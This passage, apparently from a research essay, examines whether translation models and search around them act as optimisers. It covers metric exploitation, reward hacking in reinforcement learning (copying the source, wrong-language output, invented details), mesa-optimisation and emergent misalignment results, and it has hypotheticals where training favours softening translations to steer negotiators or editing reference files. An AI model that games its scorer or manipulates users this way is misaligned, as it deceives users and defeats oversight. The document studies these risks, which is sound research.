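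|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 25.99 | 83.02 |
| Beam search | 27.75 | 83.40 |
| Beam search with a value function | 27.17 | 85.10 |
| Tree search with a value function | 27.47 | 84.97 |
| Sampling and reranking by the score itself | not possible | 85.11 |

Guidance helped only with the score that the program could compute from the source. To find out why BLEU was so hard to predict, Leblond and colleagues gave the value network different information and measured its average error on a scale from 0 to 1. With the reference, the error was 0.002 for finished translations and 0.065 for unfinished ones. With only the source, it was 0.111 for finished translations and 0.112 for unfinished ones. Seeing the rest of the translation was therefore almost useless without the reference, which shows which of many good wordings the human translator picked. This suggests a limit on how much internal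 lookahead could help a network trained on reference translations, since much of its uncertainty is about the translator's choice of words.

### A system with an objective and a network without one

A reranking system, like the tournament that Wu and colleagues ran, meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser only because of the program around the network. The network itself may have learned only to imitate reference translations.

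Value-guided search is harder to classify. The network represents an outcome, the expected final score, and this representation influences which translation comes out. But the network learned to predict the score and was never rewarded for getting a high one. It has one ingredient of a goal, a represented outcome, and the code around it supplies the other by selecting for high scores. If somebody disconnected the value output and decoded greedily, the network would still compute the same expected score, but the score would no longer affect the translation.

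### How search exploits its metric

The human reference translations in the English-German experiment scored 81.36 on multilingual BERTScore, lower than the output of greedy decoding. A program that searches for high scores therefore moves away from what people write. Leblond and colleagues found that the metric encouraged word-for-word translation. This helped at first, and in French, tree search aimed at this metric gave a higher BLEU score than beam search. With enough search, the translations became less natural, even though the score from reranking kept rising, from 84.25 with a budget of 10 network runs per token to 85.89 with 300.

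Newer metrics are trained on human ratings and are much better, but strong search can exploit them too. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 128 translations of each sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general language model, and used many metrics to select among them. Professional raters then marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. By the raters' judgment, selection by a single metric generally did no better than greedy decoding, and sometimes did significantly worse even when other neural metrics rated it significantly better.

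The next table gives error points by type of text (lower is better). MetricX is a neural metric. The combination ranks the 128 candidates by several metrics and picks the one with the best average rank.

| Texts | Greedy | Selected by MetricX | Selected by a combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-German news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.16 |
| English-German user reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 2.81 |
| English-German speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.88 |
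| Chinese-English news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Chinese-English user reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.06 |
| Chinese-English manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 1.58 |

Most of these differences are too small to be statistically reliable on their own, and each translation had only one rater. But over all six language pairs taken together, the combination was significantly better than greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that each metric has its own weaknesses, so a candidate that gets an undeserved high score on one metric rarely does well on all the others.

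One of their examples shows this weakness. A customer asks whether an order has shipped, and in the Chinese text the seller answers "not yet" and says it could ship in the afternoon. Selection by MetricX produced a fluent English sentence saying that the seller doesn't have the item in stock yet. MetricX scored this above the greedy translation, which was clumsy but accurate, while CometKiwi, a metric that compares the translation with the source, scored it below. MetricX compares candidates only with each other. That protects minimum Bayes risk decoding from odd candidates, but not from an invented detail that appears in many samples, because the repetition can look like agreement.

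These results seem to contradict the earlier success with BLEURT. Kovacs and colleagues think the difference may come from the candidate translations. In 2021, selection by a metric could make stiff translations more fluent. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, and raters preferred them to the reference translations, so selection had less to improve and the metric's mistakes mattered more.

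Using one metric to select and another to evaluate doesn't solve the problem. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, selected English-Chinese translations with COMET, another neural metric. The COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38, a gain that normally means people would clearly prefer the new translations, but BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21. In about a third of sentences, the COMET score went up while overlap with the reference went down. Scores from metrics similar to COMET were also inflated, though less so, and human ratings confirmed that the COMET scores overstated quality. The organisers of the 2025 translation competition warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that their automatic ranking may favour systems that rerank their outputs, and say that the official ranking would rely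 on human evaluation.

A more capable judge may help. For their 2026 competition entry, Wu and colleagues tested how closely different judges' rankings of eight strong translations of the same text matched those of human raters. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the best conventional metric scored 5.2 for Chinese and 8.6 for Russian. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general language model that compared the translations in pairs, scored 22.4 and 30.6. But it picked the human raters' favourite Chinese translation only 20% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice.

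The translations in this test came from many systems, and most hadn't been selected for high scores from the judge. The test therefore doesn't show how reliable the judge's scores are when a program searches for translations that score highly. Pombal and colleagues tried this with two smaller language-model judges in Chinese-English translation. Selection by either judge raised that judge's own scores but lowered the scores from the translation metrics, so language-model judges have this problem too.

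### Does outside search leave less to learn inside?

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hard-coded search might leave a network less to gain from searching internally. This makes most sense if the hard-coded search runs during training. A value network that only supplies the objective for a tree search doesn't need to look ten tokens ahead, because the search program will do that itself. However, most of the decoding methods above are used only after training, as beam search is, so they don't change what the translation network learns.

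Hubinger and colleagues also expected that most of the optimisation in models of their time would happen in training, because developers used vastly more computation to train a model than to run it. Making a million comparisons per sentence shifts that balance towards running the model, but it takes so much computation that developers have a reason to move the work back into training.

### Distilling the search

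Distillation moves search into the weights by training a network on the search's results. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush had a large translation network translate its training sentences with beam search, then trained a smaller network on those translations instead of the human ones. The smaller network then did nearly as well with greedy decoding as with beam search. In 2023, Finkelstein and Freitag did the same with the outputs of minimum Bayes risk decoding. Kovacs and colleagues mention such training as more practical when translations must be fast.

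In the example with the empty output, the network spreads its probability over four outputs before distillation, with an entropy of about 2 bits. If the search always picks the same one of the three tied paraphrases, that paraphrase becomes the only target for this source, and the target entropy falls to zero. A network that learns this perfectly gives the paraphrase a probability of 1, and greedy decoding produces it in one pass without comparing candidate outputs.

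Distillation therefore works against the suggestion from Hubinger and colleagues. The program's search no longer replaces something the network might learn, because the network is now trained to reproduce the search's results. But the network needn't learn to search. It has a fixed number of layers for each token, so it can't draw a thousand translations and compare them. In most sentences it can probably get the same answer from learned tendencies, such as avoiding the empty output and choosing the wording that resembles most of the alternatives. The loss is still the ordinary translation loss on a fixed target.

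The metric's faults can move into the weights along with its strengths. If MetricX often selects a fluent sentence with an invented detail, a network trained on its selections gets a lower loss by producing such details itself. Pombal and colleagues found evidence of a mild form of this when they used metrics to choose training data. They trained copies of Gemma-2B, a small language model, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or for their high scores on a metric. In English-Chinese translation, the model trained on random data scored 67.79 on CometKiwi, the model trained on data selected by MetricX scored 72.08, and the model trained on data selected by CometKiwi scored 72.99. The model trained on MetricX's selections likewise scored highest on MetricX. Scores mostly improved across the metrics for both models trained on selected data, so the training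 passed on a good deal of real quality, with a small bias towards the metric used for selection.

That lean could be a collection of separate habits, like the masculine default for mechanics. Or the network may learn a compact version of the metric and use it to choose between wordings, since that would help it predict which translation the search had picked. That would be closer to a goal, though only a goal about the text. We can't distinguish the two from the metrics' scores, because both would produce the same preferred wordings in familiar sentences. But distilled targets follow one consistent standard, whereas human references mix the tastes of many translators, so a compact internal standard would help the network predict its targets more than it does in ordinary training.

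Leblond and colleagues propose repeating the cycle. Search would improve the network's choices, and those choices would be used to train a new value function for the next round of search. Each round would push the network harder towards whatever the score rewards.

### Drafting before translating

A language model can also do some of the comparing in text. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, could translate a pun by writing three versions, noting that two lose the joke, and giving the third as the answer. Wu and colleagues used a simpler form of redrafting to build their pool of candidates. After the first translation, they asked the model seven times in a row to translate the text again "to make it better", each time giving it the source and its latest draft but no earlier ones.

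In tests with GPT-4o-mini across six languages, redrafting followed by reranking gave better translations than reranking independent samples on the same budget, and better than redrafting alone. So the model's revisions helped, and so did having an outside program choose among the drafts. Written reasoning made less difference to the judging. With reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement with human raters on Chinese rose only from 22.4 to 23.1, and GPT-5.4's agreement on Russian fell from 30.8 to 29.7. Wu and colleagues ran the judges at the lowest reasoning effort available, so longer reasoning might do more.

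Letting a model write drafts removes part of what keeps the network from doing its own search. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the ability to store and recall intermediate results favours mesa-optimisation, because a model no longer has to finish its computation before it produces any output. A translator limited to one pass per token has little room to compare whole sentences, but one that can write a sentence, read it back and revise it has plenty, and nobody has to program the comparison. The model then does the search itself, without an outside program, in drafts that anyone can read. The drafts may not show the whole search, because a model can settle on a version first and write a justification for it afterwards.

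The aim of the revision still comes from the prompt, and nothing in the drafts suggests that the model would keep that aim for the next text.

### Optimisation around the model

Some writers on AI risk think the network's own aims matter less than this discussion has assumed. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac imagines a very capable text predictor with no wants, no memory between calls and no ability to plan beyond a single pass. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

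The owner in the story doesn't run the program, but Veedrac describes what might happen if he did. Some of the calls would produce code that improves the program itself, by handling errors, sharing results in a database and shutting down weaker copies. The result would be a powerful system directed at making paperclips, "evolving around the model" although the model never wanted anything. The model wrote the program because training had made it good at giving good answers, and the program was one. Veedrac thinks the danger comes from strong optimisation, and that agents are only one of its tools.

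The story is a thought experiment that requires a model good enough to write a self-improving program by accident. But its central claim already holds on a small scale in translation. A network that had learned only to predict text, combined with a program that picked the highest-scoring output, produced a translation that wrongly said an item was out of stock. Looking inside the network for a wish to mislead customers would not have explained the error.

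Two features limit the danger of this kind of search. First, it is weak, since choosing the best of 128 samples applies only 7 bits of optimisation and choosing from 1,000 about 10. Reranking can pick only from texts the network already writes fairly often, so a text it would write once in a trillion attempts is practically out of reach. Tree search and repeated distillation can reach less likely texts. Second, the score depends on the candidate, the source and perhaps the other candidates, but never on what a reader does next. A company could change that without changing the network, by reranking translations of its advertisements by how many people a model predicted would buy the product. The same translator would then be part of a system that selects texts for their influence on people.

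## Reinforcement learning on translations

Selecting translations by a score doesn't change the network unless developers then train it on the selected ones. In reinforcement learning, developers use the score to train the network directly. The network still receives a source text $x$ and writes a translation $y$, but it is now trained to get a high reward $R(x, y)$ instead of to match a reference translation.

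### From a reference to a reward

Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights. The average reward for the translations it writes is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y).$$

Training moves the weights in the direction that raises $J$ fastest, called the gradient. The weights affect the probabilities but not the reward, and $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{network}}\big[R(x, y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

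This is the policy gradient. A program can estimate it by sampling a translation from the network and scoring it, then make that translation more probable in proportion to its score. Because the formula doesn't include the slope of $R$, the reward can be a BLEU score or a person's rating, as Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*.

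The supervised gradient, averaged over what human translators might write, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{translators}}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

In supervised training, a person writes the translation $y$, and every reference has the same weight. Reinforcement learning instead trains the network on a $y$ that the network wrote, weighted according to its score. The formula then uses human text only if the reward compares $y$ with a reference.

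Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities always sum to 1. A reward that is the same for every translation should therefore have no effect on the network, on average. Programs usually subtract the average reward, so that translations with below-average scores become less probable.

### Two synonyms, one slightly preferred

Suppose translators write "begin" half the time and "start" the other half, and a network has learned to do the same. A metric scores a translation 0.8 with "begin" and 0.7 with "start". Let $p$ be the network's probability for "begin", and suppose the network has one adjustable number for each word. The supervised gradient for the "begin" number is $0.5 - p$, which is zero at $p = 0.5$, so supervised training doesn't change the network. The policy gradient is $0.1 \times p(1-p)$, which is 0.025 at $p = 0.5$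 and stays positive until $p$ reaches 1, so reward training would eventually produce "begin" every time.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model $p_0$. Training then maximises

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, R(x, y) - \beta \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The best solution makes $p(y \mid x)$ proportional to $p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x, y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.02$, the odds of "begin" against "start" become

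$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times e^{0.1/0.02} = e^5 \approx 148.$$

| Training | "begin" to "start" | Entropy of the network's choice (bits) | Loss on the translators' choices (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1 to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reward, $\beta = 0.1$ | 2.7 to 1 | 0.84 | 1.17 |
| Reward, $\beta = 0.05$ | 7.4 to 1 | 0.53 | 1.63 |
| Reward, $\beta = 0.02$ | 148 to 1 | 0.06 | 3.62 |

As the penalty gets weaker, the network's output becomes narrower and it predicts human translators less well. The target entropy is 1 bit in every row, because the translators haven't changed, but the policy entropy falls almost to zero. The scorer ruled out "start", though someone who measured only the outputs might conclude that the source text did. Narrow output therefore doesn't prove that the source constrains the model, and the argument from low entropy can't rely on it once a model has trained on rewards.

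The penalty does little here because it averages over the network's own outputs. A network that never produced "start" would incur a penalty of only $0.02 \times \log 2 \approx 0.014$ and gain 0.05 in average reward. Its supervised loss would be infinite, because half of the translators wrote a word the network gave zero probability.

### Google's experiment and the dispute over rewards

Researchers tried rewards because the ordinary loss doesn't measure BLEU, the score they used to compare systems, and never trains a network to continue from its own mistakes.

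*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes an early large-scale test. Google trained networks on 36 million English-French sentence pairs until the ordinary loss stopped improving. It then trained them further by rewarding translations that shared sequences of up to four tokens with the reference translation, while keeping the ordinary loss at a small weight.

| English-French | Before reward training | After |
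|---|---|---|
| BLEU, single network | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| BLEU, eight networks combined | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| Human rating of the combined system (0 to 6) | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Human translations scored 4.82 on the same scale. The raters may have missed a small improvement because they saw only 500 examples, or the BLEU gain may not have reflected better translation. Google left reward training out of its experiments on production data because of this doubt. For English-German, BLEU for a single network didn't improve.

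The training seemed to build into the model's weights some of the improvement that had come from adjusting the decoder. Before the training, adjusting the beam search for length and for coverage of the source raised BLEU on a development set from 30.3 to 31.4. Afterwards, the same kind of adjustment raised it only from 32.0 to 32.2.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether such gains came from the reward. Their German-English network scored 30.31 BLEU before reinforcement learning and 30.73 after training on a BLEU-based reward. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the network scored 30.72.

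A constant reward should not change the network on average, but individual updates still do. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9. Nine times out of ten the program samples it and makes it slightly more probable. Otherwise the program samples another token, and the first one loses about nine times as much probability as it gains when sampled. These changes cancel out in the long run, but most single updates make the likeliest token even more likely. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. In their network trained on the BLEU-based reward, average entropy over the next token fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

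Their simulations also suggested that reinforcement learning has trouble promoting tokens that weren't already likely. A simulated model chose among 30,715 tokens, one of which earned the highest reward. Even after 100,000 updates, that token became the most probable only if it had started as the second most probable. In the real network, when the reference token wasn't the most probable, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

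Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied with experiments that separated two situations. When the rewards concerned the same data on which the network had already trained, the largest gain was about 0.5 BLEU. When a network trained on one kind of text received rewards on another, the gains were much larger:

| Further training on the new kind of text | BLEU (beam of 5) |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 |
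| Best version of the policy gradient | 24.86 |
| Minimum risk training | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on references | 29.38 |

With a lower learning rate, the constant reward helped by only about 0.1 BLEU, so the reward matters when it gives the network new information. But every version trained on an informative reward also concentrated probability on fewer tokens. This result supports the peakiness finding, though the reply disputes that peakiness explains the gains.

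The early results suggest that reinforcement learning in translation mostly selected among outputs the network was already close to producing. That puts little pressure on the network to develop a new internal mechanism, including one for pursuing goals. These results may be a poor guide to current systems, which start from much more capable models.

### What the choice of scorer does to a translator

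Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5, a general language model, with no supervised training on translation first. They trained copies of the 7-billion-parameter version on the same source texts with different rewards. One reward was BLEU, which needs a human reference, and another was COMETKiwi, which doesn't. These are the English-Chinese results:

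| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET (not used as a reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| Both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

Training on COMETKiwi alone moved the network's translations further from the human references than they were at the start. The translations may still have been better, since a good translation can use different words from the reference, and the XCOMET score also rose. But XCOMET is similar to COMETKiwi, and Pombal and colleagues found that optimising one metric inflates scores on similar metrics. The results show that the same starting network, trained on the same sources, can become quite a different translator depending on the scorer.

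Feng and colleagues set the penalty weight to zero, so nothing in the objective kept the network near its starting point. Their update rule also magnifies small differences in reward. It samples eight outputs for each source, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose four outputs use "begin" and score 0.8, and four use "start" and score 0.7. Their rewards become +1 and −1, as they would if the scores were 0.751 and 0.749. Because of this rescaling, penalty weights in such systems aren't directly comparable with the 0.02 in the synonym example.

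The networks also had to write out their reasoning before each translation, which could have encouraged them to compare alternatives. This made little difference to their scores. On English-Chinese, reward training gave a COMETKiwi score of 69.43 with written reasoning and 69.62 without it, while supervised training on the same data gave 67.25. Some other models filled the reasoning section with placeholder text, which still earned the reward for correct format. If deliberately comparing drafts had increased the reward much in this training, we would expect a clearer advantage for the networks that could do it in writing. The networks could still have compared options internally.

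Google's recent open translation models show how little reinforcement learning can rely on reference translations. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), by the Google Translate Research Team, developers first gave the general model Gemma 3 supervised training on translations, most of them by another language model. They then used five reward models at once. Two estimate translation errors from the source text, one scores how natural the output sounds, and one rewards general abilities. Only the fifth compares the output with a reference translation, which is machine-written.

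The largest model improved on MetricX, one of the metrics in the reward, from 4.04 to 3.09 (lower is better), with gains in all 55 language pairs. Professional translators found improvements in seven of the ten pairs they checked. English-Marathi, for instance, fell from 4.7 error points to 3.1. The two pairs translated into German stayed level, although the English-German MetricX score had improved from 1.63 to 1.19 on another test set. Japanese-English got worse, from 11.6 to 13.4, because of mistranslated names. These comparisons measure the combined effect of both training stages, so reinforcement learning may not be responsible for the decline.

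### How training exploits a faulty score

Searching for high scores at decoding time can select a bad translation that the metric overrates. When the metric is used in training, its errors can change the translation model itself. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a model write eight translations of each source text, then trained it on the one that scored highest. A correct translation of a heading about how to drink Red Label whisky scored 2.84. A translation into German scored 4.58, although the target language was English, and a version that added five rules about drinking responsibly scored 5.60.

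Such errors were uncommon at first. But once the network had trained on a few that scored highly, it produced more of them, which gave the scorer more chances to select them. They could stay rare through most of the training and then increase sharply.

The worst case was NLLB, an encoder-decoder built to translate among 200 languages. On less well-resourced language pairs, its average score rose by 2.4 on the metric COMET but fell from 59.4 to 41.4 on BLEURT, mainly because it wrote in the wrong language. Llama 2, a general language model, gained 11 BLEURT points on the same pairs with the same reward. This is only one comparison, and Llama 2 had the problem in other settings. Still, building a network specifically for translation evidently doesn't prevent the problem once the objective changes. When He and colleagues rejected outputs of the wrong length or language, NLLB's average BLEURT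 score rose to 65.9.

A scorer can also start out accurate and become unreliable because the translator changes. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's subtitle translations from those of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which it did with 99.5% accuracy. When they then trained Qwen on this reward, the reward kept rising, but the translations ended up worse than those from supervised training on the same sources, and some included things the speaker never said. The reward model had learned to recognise the original Qwen's faults, which differed from the new ones. Li and colleagues therefore retrained it repeatedly on the translator's latest output.

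Fixing one fault in the score can lead to new ones. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on text in one language only, with no reference translations. When they used only a quality metric as the reward, some models learned to repeat the source sentence, which the metric could rate as perfect. The researchers added a score for word alignment, which is high when most words in each text have a counterpart in the other. But a copied word aligns very well with itself, and neither score depended on which language the output was in. They then added a language check that gives the lowest possible reward to text in the wrong language. Outputs that mixed languages could still get through, so they also masked the parts in the wrong language before scoring. With the final version, one model's average rating from a separate judge model rose from 57.25 to 67.03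 across more than 1,400 language directions.

In this sequence, blocking one way to a high score led to another because training sampled many outputs under each new reward and reinforced the ones that scored well. This might look like a system with a goal, since a goal-directed system would also adapt, but the adaptation happened through training and no fixed network switched methods when copying stopped working. A network can learn to copy the source without representing the scorer.

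### When nobody can check the translation

In all these cases, researchers eventually discovered the exploitation because they had references, other metrics or people who knew both languages. In 2020, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed a harder problem, which he called "unsupervised" translation. Suppose we have a lot of text in English and in an alien language, but no translations between them and nobody who speaks both. A language model trained on all this text becomes fluent in each language. It has probably learned enough about what the texts mean to translate between them, but it's unclear how to train it to do so.

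Supervised training needs reference translations, and there are none for the alien language. Reinforcement learning needs only a score, but the available judges read English and not the alien language. They can reward a translation for being clear, coherent and plausible, but they can't check whether it is faithful. A faithful translation of a strange text might score lower than a sensible invention, and the policy gradient would then reinforce the invention.

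One possible check is to translate the English back and compare the result with the original. This tests whether the English preserves the original's information, but not whether a reader would understand it correctly. A system that always translated the alien word for "friend" as "enemy", and "enemy" back into the alien word for "friend", would pass.

Christiano used translation to illustrate the wider problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't verify the report. The problem doesn't depend on the system having goals, because a network with only learned habits would also drift towards plausible but invented translations if those earned the reward. Low policy entropy wouldn't show that the translations were accurate, since the network might give the same wrong translation every time.

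Languages with few speakers online are the closest current example of this problem. Liu and colleagues could train without references, but they had a test set with references in 101 languages, so they could tell that their patches had helped.

### Whether one sentence gives a reason to look further

Reinforcement learning does give a network an incentive to look ahead within a sentence, as Hanna and Ameisen suggested, because the network has to continue from its own words. The score for the finished translation also counts towards every token in it. If "Bon appétit" scores higher than "Enjoy dinner", the update makes "Bon" more probable, even though the higher score depends on the next word. The network could learn to write "Bon" as a habit or by anticipating the ending.

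The policy gradient doesn't reward a translation for effects beyond the sentence. In the usual setup, as Stahlberg describes it, the translator's environment consists of the source and the words it has written so far. If one wording would make a user come back tomorrow with an easier text, it earns no extra reward, because tomorrow's score doesn't appear in $R(x, y)$. The same holds when developers retrain the scorer, as Li and colleagues did. A translation can influence the next version of the scorer, but each update holds the current scorer fixed and gives no credit for that influence.

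A longer task changes this. If a system takes actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ and receives a reward after each, the policy gradient becomes

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log p_\theta(a_t \mid \text{history}) \sum_{s=t}^{T} R_s\right].$$

Each action now gets credit for everything that follows it. Suppose a system translates letters in a negotiation and receives one reward for accuracy and another if the parties reach a deal. An accurate translation of an angry letter earns 0.9, but the talks collapse. A softened version earns 0.7 and leads to a deal, which adds 1. The accurate version scores 0.2 higher as a single translation, but the softened version scores 0.8 higher over the whole task, so training would favour managing what the two sides believe about each other.

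Tools give a system more ways to affect its later rewards. A system translating a novel might save a glossary in chapter one because consistent names will raise its score in chapter ten. That is useful, but training would also reinforce altering the file of reference translations if the system could reach it. Agents that play chess or solve puzzles with access to a computer are closer to this situation than a sentence translator is.

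Besides the number of turns, it matters whether the reward depends on the wider world. He et al. mention earlier work that used implicit feedback from e-commerce. If a model were rewarded when customers clicked on the product titles it translated, training would build into the network the same selection for influence that comes from reranking advertisements by predicted sales, even though the model would still write one short text and stop.

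With a fixed metric and a single sentence, a network could in principle still learn the wider aim of getting high scores by any means. In training, it could act on this aim only by writing text that scores well, so its outputs would match those of a network that had learned only which wordings score well. Both would get the same reward, as in the maze where every door was red. But the wider aim would require the network to represent the score as something it could influence in other ways, and that representation would not increase its reward during training. The aim therefore seems unlikely to develop from one-sentence rewards alone, though a general model that had already learned such an aim elsewhere could still have it when trained to translate.

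## Translators built from general language models

Most leading translation models now start as general language models. Stap's doctoral research followed this change, beginning with 93-million-parameter translators trained from scratch and ending with fine-tuning (further training) of general models with up to 65 billion parameters. A translator made by fine-tuning has already been trained on open text, and often as an assistant too. For such models, comparing "a translation model" with "a language model" mostly means comparing two stages in the training of one network.

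### From open text to translation

In *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, Yao (2025) announced on 12 December that Google Translate would use Gemini, Google's family of general models, to translate text. The change began in the United States and India, for translation between English and nearly 20 languages. Yao's example is the idiom "stealing my thunder", which the new version translates into Spanish as "me robó todo el protagonismo" ("stole all the limelight from me") rather than word for word.

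The training of two open systems is better documented. TranslateGemma starts from Gemma 3, Google's open general model. Tower+, by the translation company Unbabel and its academic partners, starts from Gemma 2 or from Qwen 2.5, another open general model. The amounts below come from the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* and *Tower+* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025).

| Stage after the general model | Tower+ | TranslateGemma |
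|---|---|---|
| More next-token training | 32 billion tokens: 66% text in one language, 33% translation pairs, 1% instructions | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.3 million examples, about 22% of them translation tasks | 200,000 steps of 64 examples, with 30% general instructions |
| Training on preferences or rewards | Both | Rewards |

Even the specialised training stages contain a lot of general material. Most of Tower+'s fine-tuning examples concern tasks such as mathematics, code and question answering, so the model learned to be an assistant and a translator at the same time. TranslateGemma's training data included general instructions to keep the model from overfitting to translation.

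The loss also changes between training stages. During next-token training, Tower+ learned from strings containing a translation request, the source and the translation, and it also had to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning for translation usually computes the loss only on the target. *A Preference-driven Paradigm for Enhanced Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) sets the loss on the instruction and the source to zero, which leaves exactly the translation loss. The objective is then fully source-conditioned, but the network has already been trained as a general language model.

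Tower+'s 32 billion tokens include about 11 billion in translation pairs, while the translators that Caillaut and colleagues trained from scratch each processed roughly 200 billion. Tower+ needs fewer because its starting model can already handle several languages. The choice of starting model also affects translation quality. When Rei and colleagues gave Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 the same next-token training and fine-tuning, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model translated better than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose original training had covered fewer languages well.

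Some models used as translators have had no separate training stage for translation. In the same tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two general assistants of the time, received only a prompt asking for a translation. Both scored 85.2 on the quality metric XCOMET across 24 languages, compared with 83.7 for the largest Tower+ model. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't remove anything the model has learned.

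### What the last stage removes

Fine-tuning can make a general model behave more narrowly. Rei and colleagues tested earlier translators on a benchmark of open-ended questions, where a language model judged each answer against one by Qwen 2.5. ALMA-R, a larger version of the translator that Tang and colleagues used, won 0.2% of the comparisons, and another translator, GemmaX, won 0.02%. Gemma 2, a general model of the same size as GemmaX, won 13.4%. The two translators also failed on translation requests that included extra instructions, such as a date format, so Rei and colleagues had to delete those instructions to get translations.

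General models can adjust the formality of a translation on request, adapt to a specialised subject from a few examples, and use the rest of a document as context. Stap found that fine-tuning on parallel text improved general translation quality but weakened most of the special abilities he tested. The losses appeared with as few as 18,000 examples and in models from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Mixing monolingual text into the training data preserved more of these abilities.

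But these tests measure what a model does, and a model may stop doing something it can still do. If ALMA-R responds to a question by translating it, it scores zero, even if it could have worked out the answer. The loss also doesn't directly penalize an ability that the translation examples don't use. Training may still damage such an ability as a side effect, by reusing the weights it depends on, as Stap's results suggest.

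TranslateGemma's translation training contained no images, yet the largest model could still translate text in photographs, and its average error score on that task fell from 2.03 to 1.58. The general examples in the training mixture may have helped the model keep its ability to follow the request, but they can't have taught it to read pictures.

In February 2026, users found that Google Translate's new mode sometimes answered a text instead of translating it, while the older mode did not, according to Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot*. The new mode evidently still had the ability to answer questions. An encoder-decoder trained only on sentence pairs might translate a question badly or hallucinate a translation, but it has not been trained to answer.

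This is evidence only of a skill left over from assistant training. That training rewards answering questions, so a model that wrongly treats the text as a request will tend to answer it. The system's statements about itself are even weaker evidence. For instance, its output said it was running Gemini 1.5 Pro, but The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* warns that this isn't reliable information. A statement about its own wishes would be no more trustworthy, because open training text includes many conversations in which people and fictional machines talk about what they want.

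### When narrow training has broad effects

The last stage can also add behavior that nobody intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Some of the model's answers to questions unrelated to programming were then malicious, an effect they called emergent misalignment. A comparison model trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards because they gave interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

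This is relevant to translation because the training has the same form. The request corresponds to the source text, and the flawed code corresponds to the reference translation. In the later replications, the loss included only the tokens of the answer, as it does in translation training.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and found it with other kinds of data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Copies of GPT-4o trained on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on the correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to get money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The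 effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so it can't simply be a loss of safety training.

Emergent misalignment also occurs in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They sampled 30 answers to each of eight unrelated questions. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice in the same fields.

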